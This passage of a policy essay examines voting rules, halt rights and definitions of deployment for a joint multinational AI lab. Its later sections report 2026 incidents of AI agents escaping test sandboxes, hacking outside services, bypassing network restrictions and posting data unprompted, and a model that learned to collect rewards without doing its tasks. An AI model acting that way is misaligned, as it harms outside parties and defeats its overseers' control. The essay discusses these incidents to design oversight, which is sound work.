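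If enough voters reason like this, what they expect will happen. A joint lab could publish a model's weights in this way even if every member would rather it never did.

A large enough supermajority prevents this outcome. It makes a permanent decision likely to come later, so voters have less reason to act as though it were imminent. Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. As voters give more weight to the future, the loss from too low a threshold can grow without limit, while the loss from too high a threshold stays bounded. It stays bounded because, when leaving is likely to be better in the long run, some voters who would lose from it today support it to avoid a long delay.

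The right supermajority may be hard to find, so one proposed rule lets either side win permanently with a large enough margin and calls another vote if the result is closer. If never leaving the status quo is best and voters care enough about the future, this rule removes the bad outcome whatever the required margin. In the nine-member lab, six votes could approve publication of the weights and six could rule it out permanently, while a closer vote would bring the question back later. The lab would need a way to make a permanent refusal binding, which may be difficult because the member governments can amend their own treaty.

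*Brexit*, an earlier version of the same work (Moldovanu and Rosar 2019), also examines a rule that requires two successive votes to leave. After a vote to remain, the next vote can only make leaving possible again in the following period. Nobody can gain an immediate benefit from that vote, so people consider only the long run and have no reason to reopen a question they would all prefer to leave closed. The rule can cause unnecessary delay when leaving would be best. Higher thresholds make such delays more likely, so two simple majorities often do better than two supermajorities.

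Impatience can lead to hasty decisions too. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group that keeps receiving evidence until enough members vote for one of two options. Under simple majority, one extremely impatient member can make the group rush. That member would accept one option on almost any evidence, so those who prefer the other option try to secure it before the evidence turns against them. Requiring a supermajority for either option prevents the rush if only a few members are this impatient. Under unanimity, however, one extremely patient member can keep the group waiting almost indefinitely.

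In a joint lab, the impatient member might be a government facing an election, and the patient member might be a government that opposes the whole project. Chan and Suen's result supports a rule between the two extremes, and offers less support for letting a single member prolong a pause.

These models support a high approval threshold or a second vote before a permanent step, and a lab could adopt either without giving individual members the right to call a halt. None of the models lets a minority interrupt something that a majority has already started.

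### Which steps the lab can undo

If the lab plans to publish a model's weights, any halt must come between the vote and the publication. If the lab publishes on the day of the vote, a right to halt afterwards is useless. A waiting period with a second vote at the end would therefore give more protection.

If the lab offers its model as an online service, it can switch off access but cannot take back what users have already obtained, such as a working method for breaking into a common computer system. How much harm it prevents by switching off access depends on whether the harm builds up slowly and whether anyone notices it in time.

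Suppose that, in the worked example, switching off the service would prevent 90% of the loss from an unsafe deployment. The loss would then be 100 instead of 1,000, and deploying at once would be worth 9.45, which is better than giving up 1 to wait for a perfect test. An easy halt can therefore be an argument for approving a deployment, since it makes the deployment less permanent. A member with doubts might accept a limited online release if she knew she could get it stopped, but she would have little reason to accept publication of the weights on the same terms.

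Training is harder to classify. An unfinished model does nothing for the public, and a stopped run can usually resume from a saved copy. But harm can occur before release, as it did in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hastings-Woodhouse warns about theft of the weights, which would be permanent. Halting training wouldn't prevent it, because a thief could steal a copy saved the week before, so the lab would also have to secure the copies it already has.

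The case for interrupting a run therefore depends on whether continued training would increase a danger. If an interim test shows a sharp rise in the model's ability to attack computer systems, pausing for a few days of further tests could have high option value. Halting the run adds little when a member merely dislikes the planned release, because she can oppose it at the deployment vote.

### When a pause does lasting damage

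The argument for waiting assumes that a lab can resume where it left off. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible, and a pause in AI development could do permanent harm. If a safe model would have helped doctors save more patients, some people would die because of the delay. Engineers might leave for companies that are still training models. Above all, a rival might overtake the lab and stay ahead permanently.

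This last possibility can change the result of the worked example. Suppose the harm to the lab from permanently losing its lead is 200, a fifth of the harm from the disaster it wants to avoid. Waiting for the perfect test was worth 4 more than acting now, but that advantage disappears if waiting creates more than a 2% chance of losing the lead for good. For the test that catches half of the unsafe cases, the limit is 0.75%.

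Some people would rate the harm of losing the lead much higher, because they expect a less careful rival to cause the disaster that the pause was meant to prevent. If we set that harm at 1,000, the limits fall to 0.4% and 0.15%. The chance that the step is unsafe is only 0.5%, so a small increase in the danger from outside can cancel most of what a pause achieves. This is the best argument against an easy halt, and people who take the risk of disaster seriously can accept it.

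MacAskill's plan also restricts training in the member states, so a halt would hold back all the members while countries outside the project could keep training. The more completely the lab replaces its members' own efforts, the more a pause helps outsiders.

The direct costs of a short halt look modest by comparison. If all of EFAI's planned public processors stood idle for four days, the lab would lose about 1.1% of its annual allotment of 100 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, that would cost €2.2 million, compared with more than €1 billion for EFAI's first phase. A one-hour halt, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 proposal, would cost about €23,000. The costs would be lower if the processors could do other work during the halt.

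OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, which suggests that a company with strong competitors will sometimes accept a longer interruption. But we can't tell from this how much OpenAI lost by pausing, and a company that expected to lose its position permanently might not have paused.

The case for an easy halt is strongest when the halt is short, because few rivals could turn a few days into a permanent lead. If the lab has a saved model to examine and a specific test to run, it can learn something it otherwise wouldn't, and it can still choose afterwards whether to resume training or stay stopped. A pause might even lead rivals to slow down if it convinced them that the danger was real, although a lab shouldn't count on that.

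A pause of several months is harder to defend on these grounds, because the first days of testing are likely to reveal more than the last, while the chance of being overtaken grows every week. The case for a pause also depends on the lab's lead. With a six-month lead, the lab could stop for one month and still be ahead, but with a three-week lead it could not. A treaty that locks in the halt threshold and pause length for many years would apply the same terms in both situations.

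## Supermajorities, defaults and veto players when members' interests conflict

The members of a joint lab could agree on every fact about a training run and still vote differently, because the run would benefit some states and harm others. One government might host the data centre, while another expects the model to replace an industry that employs many of its voters. Members then vote based on what they want as well as what they believe, so the error-cost formula no longer gives the right threshold.

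In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider someone choosing a voting rule for a whole class of future decisions. She expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm she suffers from other people's decisions. They fall as the threshold, the share of votes required, rises, and they are zero under unanimity because she can veto anything that would hurt her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the threshold, and the rise is steep near unanimity because the others can no longer replace a member who asks for too much. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

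Suppose each of the nine members is equally likely to gain or lose from a proposal, independently of the others, and that reaching agreement takes 1 unit of effort from each member if five votes are required, doubling with each further vote. These invented figures illustrate how the best threshold depends on the stakes.

| Votes needed, of nine | Chance that a member opposes a proposal and it passes | Total cost if a loss is 5 | Total cost if a loss is 100 | Total cost if a loss is 1,000 |
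|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 1.9 | 19 | 183 |
| 6 | 7% | 2.4 | 9.2 | 74 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 4.1 | 5.8 | 22 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 8.0 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Five votes are best for the small matter, seven for the larger one and eight for the largest, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least two of the three. Buchanan and Tullock likewise favor near-unanimity for decisions that alter established rights and a lower threshold for ordinary public business. In a joint lab, changing who may use a model would resemble altering established rights, and dividing computing time between research teams would resemble ordinary business.

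The table leaves out the harm to a member when a proposal it wants fails. If that harm is as great as when a proposal it opposes passes, the member should care about its total chance of not getting its way. That chance is 36% with a threshold of five, 39% with six and 50% with nine, so simple majority is best even if reaching agreement takes no time or effort. The case for a higher threshold therefore also has to assume that passing a proposal a member opposes harms it more than blocking one it wants. A state that fears a disaster will probably accept this, but a state that has just paid for a data centre may not.

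Buchanan and Tullock also consider a rule under which any one person can order the group to act. If any resident can have her street repaired at public expense, she compares the benefit to herself with her small share of the bill, and the town repairs too many streets. Members could overuse a right to halt training in the same way, since a member who pays a ninth of the cost might order a halt that is worth much less to the lab than it costs. But this problem arises only when the benefit goes mainly to her. If a halt protects all nine members equally, she receives a ninth of the benefit and pays a ninth of the cost, so she should order it only when it is worthwhile for the lab as a whole.

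One advantage of a halt right is speed, because a single member can use it alone. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock accept that one-person rule is the most efficient if decision-making costs are all that matter. When a model is behaving dangerously, the time it takes to find five or six votes could do the most harm.

### Three members on a line from "stop" to "go fast"

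In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Each veto player accepts only what it prefers to the status quo, so a change is possible only if all of them accept it. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but cannot enlarge it.

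Suppose a lab has three members who must choose a speed from 0 (stop) to 10 (go fast). The cautious member wants 1, the middle member wants 5 and the hasty member wants 9, and each prefers speeds closer to her ideal. If the lab is at 0, the middle and hasty members would accept almost any speed. The cautious member would accept only speeds below 2, because 2 is as far from her ideal as 0 is. If she has a veto, the lab can move only to a speed below 2. Once the cautious and hasty members both have vetoes, giving the middle member one too doesn't change which moves are possible. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".

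The same vetoes can keep the lab fast. If the lab is already at 10, the hasty member will agree to slow it only to a speed above 8. At any speed from 1 to 9, every change would make either the cautious or the hasty member worse off, so the lab stays where it is. Vetoes therefore keep a lab cautious only if it starts out cautious. Tsebelis makes the general point that people should like stability if and only if they like the status quo, which he thinks is trivial but often ignored.

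Unlike a veto, a halt right lets a member change the status quo without anyone's agreement. The cautious member prefers 0 to any speed above 2, so she would halt the lab whenever it exceeded 2. If the halt lasts until she agrees to end it, the lab is confined to the same range of speeds as when it started at 0 and she had a veto. If the halt instead ends after a week and the lab returns to its old speed, she gains only a week's pause. She might also threaten a halt to win a concession on something else.

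The right to make proposals also matters. Suppose the lab's current speed is 0 and all three members have vetoes. The cautious member would propose a speed of 1, and the hasty member would propose one just under 2. If two votes out of three are enough, the hasty member can get 9, because the middle member prefers that to 0. The cautious member could still get 1 if she made the only proposal, because the others prefer 1 to 0. A lower threshold therefore gives more power to whoever drafts the training plan, which in a joint lab would often be the state that runs it from day to day.

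Members that always vote no can raise the effective threshold for the rest. Tsebelis discusses parties that vote against every government proposal, forcing the other parties to find a larger majority among themselves. If one government in the nine-member lab opposed all training, a proposal to train would need six of the remaining eight votes. If three did, it would need all six of the others.

According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, political scientists generally take for granted that more veto players make a country's commitments more credible but make it slower to adapt. Members of a joint lab might want both a credible promise not to rush and a quick response to a bad test result. A high approval threshold combined with an easy halt offers both, but the only change the lab can then make quickly is to slow down.

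### When a minority can act

Most rules that protect minorities let them block something. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls a rule that lets a minority change the status quo a submajority rule. Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, gives these examples among others:

- A fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress can force a vote in which each member's position goes on record.
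- Four of the nine Supreme Court justices can put a case on the court's agenda.
- Under the Seven Member Rule, a minority on certain congressional committees can require the executive branch to hand over information.
- A set share of a state's voters can put a question on the ballot or force an election to recall an official.
- In many international organisations, a minority of members can call an emergency session.

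Vermeule defends such rules mainly because they let a minority make the majority explain itself in public, which can benefit the whole institution. In nearly all of his examples, the minority controls only whether a question is considered or information is disclosed. For example, four US Supreme Court justices can have the court hear a case but cannot decide it.

Vermeule's accountability argument clearly supports a right to demand a recorded vote on a training run or to see the test results. It supports a right to halt the run only until the members have voted. Suppose three of the nine member governments can stop a run until all nine have voted on it, and five votes are then enough to restart it. This serves Vermeule's purpose, because the majority has to defend its position but can then proceed. If restarting takes six votes, however, four members can keep the run stopped even after everyone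 has explained their position. Accountability doesn't justify that extra power, so its defenders would have to argue from the danger of the run instead.

Law & Liberty's *Supermajority Rules, Submajority Rules, and the Regulation Freedom Amendment* discusses a US proposal that falls near the line between letting a minority force a vote and letting it block a decision. Under the Regulation Freedom Amendment, Congress would have to vote on any regulation that a quarter of either house opposed. A rival bill, the REINS Act, would instead require a vote on every regulation with large economic effects, but the article points out that officials could manipulate the estimate of those effects. A joint lab would face a similar choice. It could hold votes at fixed checkpoints, though staff might understate a model's abilities to stay below the trigger, or it could let a minority demand votes, in which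 case the objectors would choose which decisions go to a vote.

A majority can also reverse a minority's decision. If three members halt a training run and five restart it an hour later, the halt achieves very little. Vermeule replies that other rules and norms can protect a minority's decision, and that an institution can limit submajority rules to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing information. For a joint lab, this suggests combining the halt with a duty to give every member the evidence behind it. The majority could still restart the run, but the other governments would already have seen the evidence.

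Accountability also depends on whether citizens can see how their government voted, and a lab working on dangerous capabilities would keep many things secret. Even a published vote may reveal little if an absence has the effect of a no vote, because a government can stay away and then claim that it had other business. Vermeule argues in his paper on absolute voting rules that this can sometimes be good, because it protects representatives from narrow interest groups. A small state might value the same protection from a powerful ally that wants a training run to go ahead.

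### Who sets the default

In the nine-member lab, a training run with five supporters cannot start if starting requires six votes, but it continues if stopping requires six, since at most four members would vote to stop it. The same threshold can therefore give opposite results, depending on whether the treaty forbids training until members approve it or allows training until members vote to stop it.

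With a threshold of six, the default decides the outcome only when members split five to four for or against training. With a threshold of eight, it also decides splits of six to three and seven to two. So the higher the threshold, the more a government gains by getting the default it wants.

The length of an approval can make training easier or harder to pause, even if the voting threshold stays the same. If members approve a five-year training programme by six votes, each later run can count as a continuation that needs no vote. If approvals lapse after three months, supporters have to win six votes again each time. Negotiators who focus only on whether the threshold should be six or seven could overlook the approval period, which matters more.

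The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a default that favours going ahead. In some circumstances its rules make mining easy to approve, even though the foreword to its *Unofficial Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) calls the deep seabed the common heritage of humankind.

The International Seabed Authority's voting rules come from the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, which the UN General Assembly annexed to its *Resolution 48/263* (1994). The Authority's Council has 36 members. If they can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and it still fails if a majority in any of the Council's four chambers opposes it. Three chambers have four members each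 and represent large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters. The fourth represents developing states.

The rule changes once the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, which votes by simple majority, recommends a mining plan. The Council must then approve the plan unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan counts as approved at the end of a set period, normally 60 days.

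With all 36 members voting, it takes at least 24 votes to approve a plan that the Commission has not recommended or to reject one that it has. The Commission's recommendation therefore decides the outcome if between 13 and 23 members favour a plan. The chambers make it even harder to reject a recommended plan. If two of the four investor states support it, there is no majority against it in their chamber, and it passes even if the other 34 members of the Council vote to reject it.

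The agreement also limits the Council's ability to block mining by delay. A state whose company wants to mine can ask the Council to complete the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses that deadline while an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan. The Authority had not adopted its mining regulations when it published its consolidated text in 2025.

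Wolfrum (1995) notes that many of the Authority's decisions need two organs, one with the right of initiative and one with the final say, and that the 1994 agreement strengthened this arrangement. For mining plans, the right of initiative becomes much more valuable because the final say is so hard to use.

States that had paid most of a joint lab's costs might ask for a similar rule, under which a training run recommended by the lab's technical committee would go ahead unless six of the nine governments rejected it. The rule could also favour caution, if a halt recommended by the committee stood unless six governments rejected it. In either case, the governments would have to look closely at who sat on the committee.

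### Objections to supermajorities

McGann (2004) argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it gives that minority the best chance of overturning a decision that hurts it. This contradicts a common defense of supermajorities, which is that they protect minorities.

Suppose the nine-member lab has blocs of four, three and two members. With a threshold of five, any two blocs can pass a proposal together, so the smallest is as useful an ally as the others. With a threshold of seven, the two larger blocs can pass a proposal by themselves, and neither can pass one with only the smallest bloc's help. The smallest bloc then has no influence, even though the higher threshold was supposed to protect it. With a threshold of eight, it regains influence because no proposal can pass without its support.

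McGann's argument is about decisions that a later vote can reverse. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so a minority that it would harm needs protection before the vote. His argument also does not support giving one member the right to halt a run. It favours letting five members stop a run already under way when the treaty would otherwise require six.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules undermine equal respect for voters' judgement, because everyone can see that the smaller number has beaten the larger. Crowds in the ancient world often decided by shouting, and in her account counting votes arose as a way of recognising that each voter's judgement deserved equal respect. Vermeule, who summarises her historical study in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, finds it plausible, though impossible to prove,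 that repeated defeats of this kind have damaged goodwill in the US Senate.

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that supermajority rules still treat all voters alike, though they give up May's condition of treating both options alike. Vermeule accepts that voters have equal rights in this sense before a decision, but he thinks it is usually clear in practice which group will benefit. It would also be clear in a joint lab, where everyone would know which governments wanted to slow down.

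Schwartzberg's objection is weaker when the voters are governments. If Luxembourg and Germany have one vote each, the lab already gives their citizens very unequal influence, and a majority of states may represent a minority of people. She also accepts supermajorities where one outcome really needs to be harder to reach, as in criminal trials. People who expect a mistaken deployment to be catastrophic think the joint lab is such a case.

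States have also required supermajorities. The US Constitution took effect only after nine of the thirteen states had agreed to it, which Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* presents as part of a design that relied on supermajorities to check the public. But a general supermajority rule lets a minority block a decision whether its reasons are good or bad. The Journal of Democracy essay *When Should the Majority Rule?* says that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of minorities but arguably not their rights. Four governments could use a blocking minority to protect their people from a dangerous model, but they could also block a good model because it would compete with their own software companies.

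### Changing the thresholds

A supermajority threshold offers less protection if a smaller majority can amend it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) describes a case in California, where school bonds needed the support of two-thirds of voters, but a ballot initiative could change that rule with only half. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold for bonds to 55%. It passed with 53.4%, which would not have been enough to approve a bond under either rule.

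Barbera and Jackson call a voting rule self-stable if the group would not use that rule to replace it. A threshold of *s* votes is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least *s* members prefer. A treaty can also set a separate threshold, *S*, for changing *s*. The pair is then self-stable if there is no replacement for *s* that at least *S* members prefer.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, members choose a threshold before they know which future proposals they will support, although each knows how likely she is to support one. Suppose the lab has five keen members, each with an 80% chance of supporting a proposed step, and four cautious members, each with a 30% chance. All care equally about getting their way, whether they support a step or oppose it. By Barbera and Jackson's formula, each keen member would prefer a threshold of three votes, and each cautious member would prefer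 seven.

If five members are keen to proceed and four are cautious, a threshold of six votes for both approving steps and changing the rule is stable, because the keen members need a sixth vote to lower it. If only five votes are needed to change the rule, the keen members lower the threshold for approving steps. A threshold of five for both purposes is also unstable. The keen members would reduce it to three, and the four cautious members would then have enough votes to raise it again.

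Barbera and Jackson prove that every group has some self-stable pair of thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for amendments. They find that a simple majority for decisions works well when the supermajority for amendments suits the group, but the common combination of a simple majority for decisions and two-thirds for amendments is unstable in some groups.

A halt right that one member can use needs a separate amendment rule. If one vote were also enough to change the right, any member could abolish it. If changing it took six votes, six governments that wanted a training run could abolish the right and then start training. Unanimity would prevent that, but it would also let a member that kept misusing its halt right veto any reform. If an amendment took eight votes, the other eight members could take the right away from that member, but they could also take it away from a lone objector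 who was correct.

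## What counts as deployment, and what a halt stops

Governments that lack the votes to approve a deployment can get around the threshold, without amending the treaty, by describing the deployment as something that needs no vote. Suppose five of the nine members want their civil servants to use a new model. Deployment takes six votes, but the treaty lets the lab's director approve tests without a vote. The five propose a six-month evaluation in which 20,000 officials try the model in their ordinary work. The officials then use the model as they would have after a deployment, without a sixth government having agreed to it.

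Conversely, if members can halt "deployment", a government that dislikes the model can claim that three engineers running it on a sealed computer have deployed it. The voting thresholds will do little to constrain members until the treaty defines which activities they apply to.

### How existing laws define deployment

Treaty drafters would probably start from existing laws, which differ in how they treat a developer's own use of a model.

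Under the EU AI Act, "placing on the market" means the first supply of an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, including the supplier's own use. Internal use can therefore count as putting into service, but only for a system, meaning a model built into a working application. The Act's special duties for the most capable models depend on placing a model on the market. According to one recital, the duties for models should not apply if a developer uses its model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

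Under California's SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use is not deployment, but large developers must assess the catastrophic risks it creates and send summaries to a state agency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation as well, according to its *Pacing our model development*.

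The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions that included training and evaluation. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law, so deployment now means supplying a model to others, and separate duties cover internal use. The act takes effect in January 2027.

None of these definitions would work well in a joint lab. The member states own the lab, so it is unclear whether a ministry that uses the model is a third party. If it isn't, all nine governments could use the model throughout their administrations without this counting as deployment. If it is, the five governments in the example could use California's exception for evaluation, since they would only have to argue that evaluation was the main purpose of their trial.

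*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment more broadly, as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. That would include the officials' trial and an engineer's use of the model to write the lab's own code. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Research includes using models in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems, so the boundary between research and internal deployment depends on how well the sandbox isolates the model.

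### Harm during a test

OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The harm reached outsiders during a test, so a vote on deployment would not have prevented it.

Anthropic had similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems from a test environment that another organisation ran and had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and large training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Both companies had protected the activities they considered most dangerous,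 but the incidents came from an activity they had put in a different category.

OpenAI first stopped inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters, wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check the new safeguards. Customers kept their access throughout.

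Anthropic paused outside evaluations of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted most of them but kept some paused that still needed manual review or a better monitor.

OpenAI's second pause was wider. In September, an agent in a training run found a way around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

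This wording doesn't make clear what stopped. "With tool-use" could qualify inference alone or all three activities. If it qualifies all three, pre-training could have continued, because it uses no tools. The phrase also doesn't distinguish use by staff from use by customers. When OpenAI restarted on 1 October, it named reinforcement learning and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That suggests customers had kept their access, and perhaps that pre-training had never stopped. A company can tolerate this ambiguity because the managers who write the order also interpret it, but nine governments would argue about what the order meant while the machines were running.

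### Which activities need a vote, and which a halt should reach

The incidents suggest that what a model can reach matters more than what its developers call the activity. The table applies this to a joint lab's main activities.

| Activity | Vote before it starts? | What a halt should do | Precaution when stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes, above a computing limit | Stop it at the next save | Save the whole training state |
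| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Stop the agents at once | Keep older saved versions |
| Evaluation with tools or internet access | Only with live internet access, or outside the lab with reduced safeguards | Stop it at once | Keep monitoring on and preserve logs |
| Internal research use | Yes | Stop use with tools | Let listed safety research continue |
| Limited release | Yes, for a stated group | Stop adding users, then cut access if necessary | Give users time to switch, unless the danger is immediate |
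| Public release | Yes | Withdraw the model if the order names it | Keep an older model available |
| Release of weights | Yes | Block publication | Secure the copies prepared for release |
| Agents already running | Covered by the vote on the activity that launched them | Block outside actions at once | Record unfinished work |

#### Training

A vote on "a larger training run" needs a measure of size, and anyone who wants to avoid the vote can split one large run into several small ones. The treaty should therefore count all the computing that goes into a model, including any used for earlier versions it builds on. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers to base the trigger for reports on a model's abilities on effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods. The increase that triggers a report could be large or small. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests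 at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

During pre-training, the model only predicts text and has no tools, so a halt can usually wait for the next scheduled save. Along with the weights, the lab should save the settings of the training algorithm and a record of how far the run has got through the data. Otherwise, the resumed run won't be the one that members approved.

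A delay before the run starts avoids this problem. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants developers to assess risks before training or internal deployment, and wants regulators to have the power to block either.

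Members should vote separately on reinforcement learning because the model acts during it, for example by writing and running code. Approving every training environment would be impractical. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. A lab that keeps repairing environments would need constant votes. Members could instead approve a type of access, such as running code without an internet connection, and vote again only if the lab wants to go beyond it.

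OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. In a joint lab, that would make approval depend on up-to-date evidence. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so on their own they would leave internal and external deployment without an equivalent check.

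The most recent saved version may already contain the fault that caused the halt. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company could do this because it had a copy from before the behaviour appeared. A joint lab should therefore keep a series of saved versions, protected as carefully as the finished model.

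#### Tests and internal use

Most tests in a sealed environment should go ahead without a vote, because requiring one before every evaluation would deprive members of the evidence they need for their other votes. The case for a vote is stronger before giving a model live internet access or sending it to outside testers with its safeguards reduced, which realistic tests of hacking ability often require. Anthropic points out that such tests reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and that testers may run them thousands of times. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint for access to additional systems is closer to what the lab needs than a rule that treats all evaluations alike.

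An order to stop a test also has to work quickly. In the September incident, OpenAI's automatic switch failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The control sits in the computing infrastructure, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch. Without something similar, a joint lab's halt right could be legally valid but slow to take effect.

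Monitoring should continue after the activity it covers has stopped, because an agent may have left programs running elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. That makes it an obvious thing to switch off during a halt, so the treaty should forbid doing so. Logs also need protection, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend storage that nobody can edit afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

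Internal research use should need approval even after good test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a limited group of staff use a model built for long tasks, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. A joint lab could likewise start with a small group and vote again before giving every researcher access.

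A halt that stops all research would also stop the work that might show whether the danger is real. In August, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to more secure environments first, so that it could restart before other projects. But once members know that safety research can continue, every team has a reason to describe its project as safety research. The exception should therefore cover only projects on a list that members saw before the halt.

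#### Release

A vote to approve a limited release should specify who gets access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities before expanding access to more defenders. If members of a joint lab approved such a plan, their vote should cover only the stated group, and expanding access should require another vote. Otherwise, the pilot could become a public release without their approval.

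People depend on a model after its public release, and switching it off without notice could disrupt a hospital or a tax office. Halting the training of the next model doesn't require switching off released ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the US and China that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. A joint lab could follow the same principle by leaving released models alone unless the halt order names them. If a released model is the source of the danger, the lab can offer users an older one instead.

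Publishing the weights needs its own vote, and a halt before publication should also cover copies already on their way to outside hosts.

#### Agents already running

An order that forbids new uses of a model may not stop agents that started work the day before. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat who can stop "an agent already running" as a separate question from who can stop training or deployment. They note that agents may keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. A joint lab should keep a register of running agents and give each one an expiry time.

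Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm, such as when it is moving a hospital's records from one database to another. The lab could block new outside actions immediately but let a named person finish or reverse a task in progress. OpenAI does something similar with Astra. If its monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before it continues, but a task running through the API stops.

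Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work either. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. The joint lab would have to trace what its agents had left behind, which is another reason to preserve the logs.

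### Narrow and broad halts

A halt can be narrow, stopping one run or one type of environment, or broad, stopping everything that uses the same model or even all of the lab's work. A narrow halt disrupts less work, which can justify a lower halt threshold or a longer pause.

In the earlier example, where wrongly continuing did 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing, one member's objection justified a complete stop of about ten days. If the harm from delay is proportional to the share of work stopped, the same objection justifies stopping a fifth of the work for about 50 days. If this narrower halt is only half as likely as a complete stop to cover the source of danger, the limit falls to about 25 days. If it misses the source altogether, the objection doesn't justify it for any length of time.

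Whether a halt stops the source of a problem depends on how much the lab knows about the cause. OpenAI's September incident involved a gap in network controls that other training runs might have shared, so stopping only the affected run could have left them exposed. Anthropic could stop particular environments because it had a way to sort them by risk.

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped all tool-using runs in its research clusters that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. A joint lab that doesn't yet know what went wrong could likewise start with a broad halt and narrow it after a few days. If the cause is clear from the start, such as a single faulty environment, the broad halt would achieve little.

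### A sample clause and two hard cases

A treaty could define its terms by what the model can reach and who uses it, so that the stated purpose matters less. The numbers in this example are invented:

- **Deployment** means using a model for real work, or connecting it to live systems outside the lab, whatever the user calls the activity. It includes use by the lab's staff and by member governments.
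- **A test** is an activity that assesses a model in a sealed environment, involves no more than 100 people and ends within 30 days. The lab counts all tests of the same model together. Members must vote on any other use as a deployment, except for training they have already approved.
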